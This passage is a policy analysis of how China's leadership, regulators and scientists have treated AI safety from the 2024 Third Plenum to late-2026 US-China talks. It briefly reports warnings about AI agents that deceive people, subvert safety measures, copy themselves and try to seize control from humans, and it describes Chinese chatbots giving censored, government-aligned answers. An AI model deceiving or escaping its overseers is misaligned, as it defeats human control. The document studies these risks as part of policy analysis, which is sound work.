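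Other translators read the ambiguous word *anquan* differently. BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) refers to an "AI security supervision system". The Party's own choice of "safety" supports Sheehan's reading only slightly, because official translations render the word inconsistently.

Sheehan relies more on where the clause appears. The CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024) puts it in item 51, on public security, within a part on national security. The item begins with major emergencies and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and the monitoring of biological risks, and ends with a sentence on cybersecurity and AI. Generative AI comes up separately in item 40, on managing the internet and public opinion.

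Sheehan infers that the clause is about large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He says "with confidence" that it does not refer to the Party's worries about AI-generated content.

Sheehan is probably right about content, since the drafters put that subject elsewhere, where it naturally fit. The placement in item 51 is weaker evidence that they were thinking of AI escaping human control. Rules against factory accidents involving AI, or against hackers who attack AI systems, would fit item 51 just as well, and the same sentence also covers cybersecurity. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, didn't make Sheehan's distinction. It presented the planned safety system as part of the effort to manage generative AI, and traced the idea to Xi's 2023 initiative.

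### How officials explained the clause

Sheehan saw "mixed signals" in official commentary over the following weeks. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention the catastrophic risks that concern Western safety researchers. An op-ed in the *People's Daily* came much closer, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

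The explainer is probably the Party study guide *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, part of which the translation project Interpret: China has published. Its answer on the AI clause has the same list of risks, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. Other passages in the answer fit Sheehan's reading better than the list does. The answer warns of "unpredictable security risks" from a disruptive technology, tells readers to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later", and rejects growth at the expense of safety. It cites American safety standards, the EU's AI regulation and the British summit as examples of other countries taking the subject seriously.

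Ng says that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials, which would give these passages great weight. But Interpret: China attributes the guide to teams at two Party publishing houses. The answer is best read as an authorized explanation rather than as evidence of what Xi himself fears.

After the plenum, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen described AI policy in more familiar terms. On 12 August he told the state news agency Xinhua that China would develop its own large models and computing power and write standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuses he wanted to prevent, according to Concordia AI's summary, were fake information, leaks of personal information and intellectual property violations. Sheehan's article, published two weeks later, does not mention the interview.

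Zhuang was talking about what the plenum meant for cyberspace, his agency's own field, so his list doesn't settle what the Central Committee intended. But it shows how a general call for AI *anquan* could lead to more of the work the CAC was already doing. Much would depend on which agency was put in charge, and Sheehan notes that several were competing to lead on AI.

State media also gave the scientists' fears some coverage. On 17 July, while the plenum was in session, Xinhua published an article about AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. Concordia AI found that the article refers to the paper by Yao, Hinton and Bengio. This is a rare case in which a specific scientific warning can be traced to official media, though not to the plenum's decision.

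### How far Sheehan pressed his reading

Sheehan first reacted to the clause in a social media thread that Bit Wise quotes, calling it "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership and that leaders intended to act. He added, "Big deal, imho." In the August article, he more cautiously called the clause "potentially consequential".

In September he went further, telling Colville that this was the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety rather than content, in such a high-level document. He said some of the explanatory documents used terms that the Party had previously applied to large industrial accidents. He also said that the term AI safety, in policy documents and at the International Dialogues, referred "quite specifically" to AI escaping human control or to other catastrophes caused by the most powerful models,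 and would not include deepfakes.

That description fits the Dialogues well, but neither the plenum decision nor the study guide fully supports it. The guide lists jobs and privacy, and concern about industrial accidents is different from concern about losing control of AI. When Colville asked how well Party leaders understood AI, Sheehan said "we don't really know".

### What would count as action

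Sheehan expected China's work on AI safety to grow alongside its work on capabilities, and did not expect concern about safety to slow the country down. He thought its leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as they were about safety, and that catching up would remain a top priority. Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party saying: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

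Sheehan called binding international agreements on frontier AI "a long shot", because the United States and China distrust each other and each would want to be first to build an extremely powerful system. He saw more hope for narrow technical cooperation. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because Americans were safer if their rival had it too. Nobody has invented an equivalent for AI, and Sheehan thought sharing one would face enormous obstacles even if it existed.

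Sheehan proposed watching whether China would give more power to institutions focused on frontier AI safety, or create new ones. Regulators could, for example, require developers to pass tests designed by existing safety laboratories. Creating a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023 would be an even stronger signal. Rumours of one circulated throughout 2024, but the government had announced nothing. Shanghai's city government had set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance on 8 July, a week before the plenum, though Concordia AI had seen no news of its activity by early 2025.

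Sheehan wrote that a national body's mission, leadership and bureaucratic powers would show what the government wanted from it. These became practical questions when the China AI Safety and Development Association emerged. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), is about the association.

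## What China did and said about AI safety after August 2024

On 9 September 2024, thirteen days after Sheehan's article, the standards committee TC260 published a general framework for managing AI risks. The English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), lists 26 risks, two of which belong to frontier AI safety. One is that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The other, last on the list, is that AI might gather resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". Sheehan had not been able to tell which risks the Party had in mind. TC260, which works under the internet regulator, the CAC, had now named the two that most worry Western safety researchers.

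TC260 proposed few measures against these risks. To prevent weapons misuse, it said developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets and trace what customers use their systems for. It classed loss of control as an "ethical" risk, in the same group as discrimination. The technical measures for that group are to filter out discrimination and give AI systems in key sectors good emergency controls. Neither measure specifically addresses a system that copies itself or resists its operators. TC260 also proposed registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, which could become a rule on frontier AI if a regulator set the level.

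The rest of the list shows how much the word *anquan* can cover. It includes threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips. In January 2025 the committee published a draft list of standards it might write, and Concordia AI notes that some would deal with loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### The companies' pledge

In December 2024 the industry alliance AIIA announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, had signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, called the commitments part of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and the United States. He found that their language was similar, and sometimes identical, to that of the commitments Zhipu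 and 15 other companies had made in Seoul in May 2024. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal structures for safety.

However, the Seoul signatories also agreed to define red lines and say what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese pledge has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line on open-source models, but it lacks this central commitment. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to encourage AI. The omission weakens his case for a consensus, because red lines are the part of the Seoul text most likely to stop a company from releasing a model.

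Singer also thought the pledge might foreshadow regulation, since the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 had come before the CAC's first two rules.

Chinese companies' later record on AI safety is mixed. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by the summer of 2025, though compliance was patchy worldwide. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. That autumn Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and that the developer of Kimi, another Chinese model, had curbed the model's use in cyberattacks. Chinese companies were doing more on safety than in August 2024, but the Seoul commitments may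 not be the reason.

### CnAISDA

In February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, China created a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Whether China would create such a body was the clearest test of Sheehan's August 2024 article.

Several groups had competed for the role. Singer and colleagues trace the first public mention of the idea to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised it. Over the following months, institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

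A network design won out, so the government did not have to choose among the rivals. The network's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and the ministry think tank CAICT. Singer and colleagues do not identify a formal head, but the association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. They name four people as central to building the association: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Fu does not appear on the association's website, but she presented the association in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

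As of June 2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government. It did not test models. It seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. Its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Fu wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government gave it, though they suspected the state planning commission.

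Sheehan had proposed to examine mission, leadership and powers, and CnAISDA's leadership supports his argument best. Yao had told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and the association's launch document called for early warning of systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But Sheehan had defined the core mission of the British and American institutes as testing frontier systems, and CnAISDA had neither that mission nor any power over developers. CnAISDA therefore only partly meets his indicator, because it shows that the scientists had gained official standing but not that the state had built a new capacity to find dangerous models.

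Some of its members do have that capacity. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab published a plan for reducing frontier risks, along with results from its own tests, according to AI Frontiers. Sheehan's weaker indicator was a requirement that developers pass such laboratories' tests, but regulators had not imposed one either.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in global discussions. They see the Politburo's second study session on AI, held in April 2025, as better evidence that top leaders were concerned. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It is stronger evidence than the *People's Daily* op-ed Sheehan had relied on in August 2024, which they point out was written by an official in Jiangsu province. But the summary does not make clear which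 risks the Politburo meant.

### Colville's objection

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, who had interviewed Sheehan the year before, argued that Western analysts were seeing a convergence that had not happened. He named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark. Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but he has two objections to this optimism. The first is that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength and puts its own political goals at the centre, which limits what Chinese scientists and companies can do. The second is that some of what the Party-state calls AI safety is itself unsafe by the standards of freer societies. He cites the safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion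 as a catastrophic risk.

His main evidence is a group of standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and took effect on 1 November. They turned TC260's earlier document on generative AI into national standards. Developers must filter training data and test models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. The tests cover 31 risks. Some match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability".

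A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, tests whether a model's answers reflect the view that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism and extremism, and that negative foreign opinion of China can endanger national security. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge contributed to the standards. Colville infers that they probably understood "safety" in the pledge the same way.

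He also asked chatbots made by Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and described the government's work for ethnic minorities instead. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. In response to another question, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process".

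The standards are strong evidence about priorities because, unlike a pledge or a speech, they show what companies must do. Companies can't legally launch a public chatbot in China without passing the CAC's review. The chatbot tests show that political requirements affect the products, but they are only an illustration because they put a few questions to three models. Neither the standards nor the tests show whether the same companies worry about weapons or loss of control, since a developer can censor answers about Taiwan and also test whether its model would help someone with pathogens. The ten companies' role in writing standards is even weaker evidence of what they think safety means, because any company that has to comply with a standard has good reason to help write it.

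Colville's criticism therefore weakens Singer's "consensus" more than Sheehan's article. Sheehan had written that China's early rules were about content, and he argued only that a second concern was growing alongside the first. Evidence about catastrophic risk can't rebut Colville's separate point about values, because if political censorship by AI is a serious harm, China's safety rules cause some of the harm they should prevent.

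### Framework 2.0

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that it has an "unwavering focus" on content and also covers catastrophic risks more fully than the first version did. Their reading is in effect a reply to Colville, whom they do not address.

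The new version warns that terrorists could learn about weapons from AI systems that search outside sources. It also says criminals could train "malicious models" from open-source ones. That is a significant admission because Chinese developers release many of their best models openly. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep the final say at critical stages. TC260 also proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote an expert commentary on the framework, counted the attention to extreme risks among its most important changes.

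Sheehan and Singer cite the exclusion of weapons data from training as a countermeasure in version 2.0, but version 1.0 already included it in almost the same words. For open-source models, the only remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience. The framework did come with an official English translation, and TC260 linked the first version to Xi's international initiative, but the committee released version 2.0 at the CAC's cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN meetings a week later. The follow-up work makes their conclusion convincing. The first version had led within months to a plan for Chinese standards, and the CAC had since put standards on labelling AI-generated content into effect. Ten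 days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

The framework is not binding. It shows what experts around the regulator think is worth preparing for, but not how officials would choose if safety conflicted with growth. Sheehan and Singer write that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and they expect content to remain the top priority. Colville agrees with that order and differs from them mostly on how much the newer concerns matter.

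### "AI safety in parallel"

The United States and China had held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that November that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the talks then stopped. Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up a new dialogue. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes this as a promise to end a two-year freeze. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, which introduces a conversation with Sheehan and former White House official Julian Gewirtz, links the renewed interest to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had upset expectations about what frontier systems could do.

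In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published that July, Sheehan (2026) set out what such talks could achieve. He still thought a binding, enforceable agreement was probably impossible. He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and they exchange information that helps both. For example, they could share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators.

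Some of this knowledge also helps build more capable models. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. This extends his 2024 comparison with Cold War nuclear safety devices, though the United States and China would now share test methods and experience instead of a finished device.

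A second purpose of the talks would be to inform each side about the other's safeguards. A side that knows nothing about them will assume there are none and race harder. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe Chinese promises, but he thinks they can tell in a long technical conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. That seems right, but a government can still ignore the well-informed experts it sends, and Sheehan concedes that understanding does not guarantee action. He also says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for looser controls on chip exports.

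McGuire takes a harder line in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. Both men would keep the talks narrow, but McGuire thinks American pressure can produce Chinese safety measures, while Sheehan thinks a half-hearted concession to a foreign government would not make a complex technology safe.

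### The slowdown debate

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. He argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model.

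A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Some foreign commentators concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) disagree in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, published in November. They point out that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already said in June and July that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered those statements, but the government did not respond. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that the official anger in September was overwhelmingly about how Amodei described China, and only slightly about the pace of AI development. The comparison supports their view but doesn't prove it, because Amodei's essay also contained a detailed plan, which gave Beijing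 more to object to.

Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection. Some Chinese writers doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible, much as Americans did. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response, but Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". They do not name the concerned members, and those who talk to an American think tank may well be more sympathetic than their colleagues.

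The regulator's own documents support the distinction between rejecting Amodei and rejecting his worry. On 14 September, the day the state news agency carried the "fearmongering" remark, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The new version has a separate appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It still describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, so it gives little support to the idea that the committee wants a slowdown.

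### The September summit and after

Xi met Trump again in late September, and the two agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the Chinese account, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

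This kind of channel fits Sheehan's modest proposal better than it fits hopes for a treaty. It could help the two governments exchange information, but it would not by itself oblige either country to test anything. By 19 November the two leaders were publicly far apart on wider rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump's position need not end a dialogue between the two governments, but it does make Xi's position easy to hold, since Xi can call for cooperation without having to accept new limits on Chinese companies.

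### Binding rules and the sceptical reading

More than two years after the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, China does not appear to have adopted a binding rule aimed specifically at weapons misuse or loss of control. A revision of its cybersecurity law added a provision on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the provision created no new obligations for developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to make more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still reporting on experts' drafts of a national AI law.

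Regulators did extend binding rules to other areas. Sheehan points to labelling requirements for AI-generated material, tight limits on companion chatbots, and early safeguards for AI agents. China also already has a system it could use to enforce a rule on frontier AI. Concordia AI explains that regulators get access to a public chatbot before its release, and that both provincial and national authorities must approve it. They could add questions about pathogens or deception to the tests, probably more easily than a country that has to build such a system from scratch.

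The best argument for a sceptical reading of China's safety debate is that they have not done so. On this view, officials care about content and enforce rules on it, but leave catastrophic risk to voluntary frameworks, scientists' statements and a body that mostly talks to foreigners. Some Chinese assessments support this reading. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that loss of control was a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

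This evidence shows that the concern has had a low priority, but it doesn't show that the concern isn't sincere. A government interested only in its image abroad would have little reason to include loss of control in three successive documents for its own standards writers, or to have a think tank rank the risk. The ranking may be changing. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had itself flagged loss of control and the dangers of combining AI with biology.
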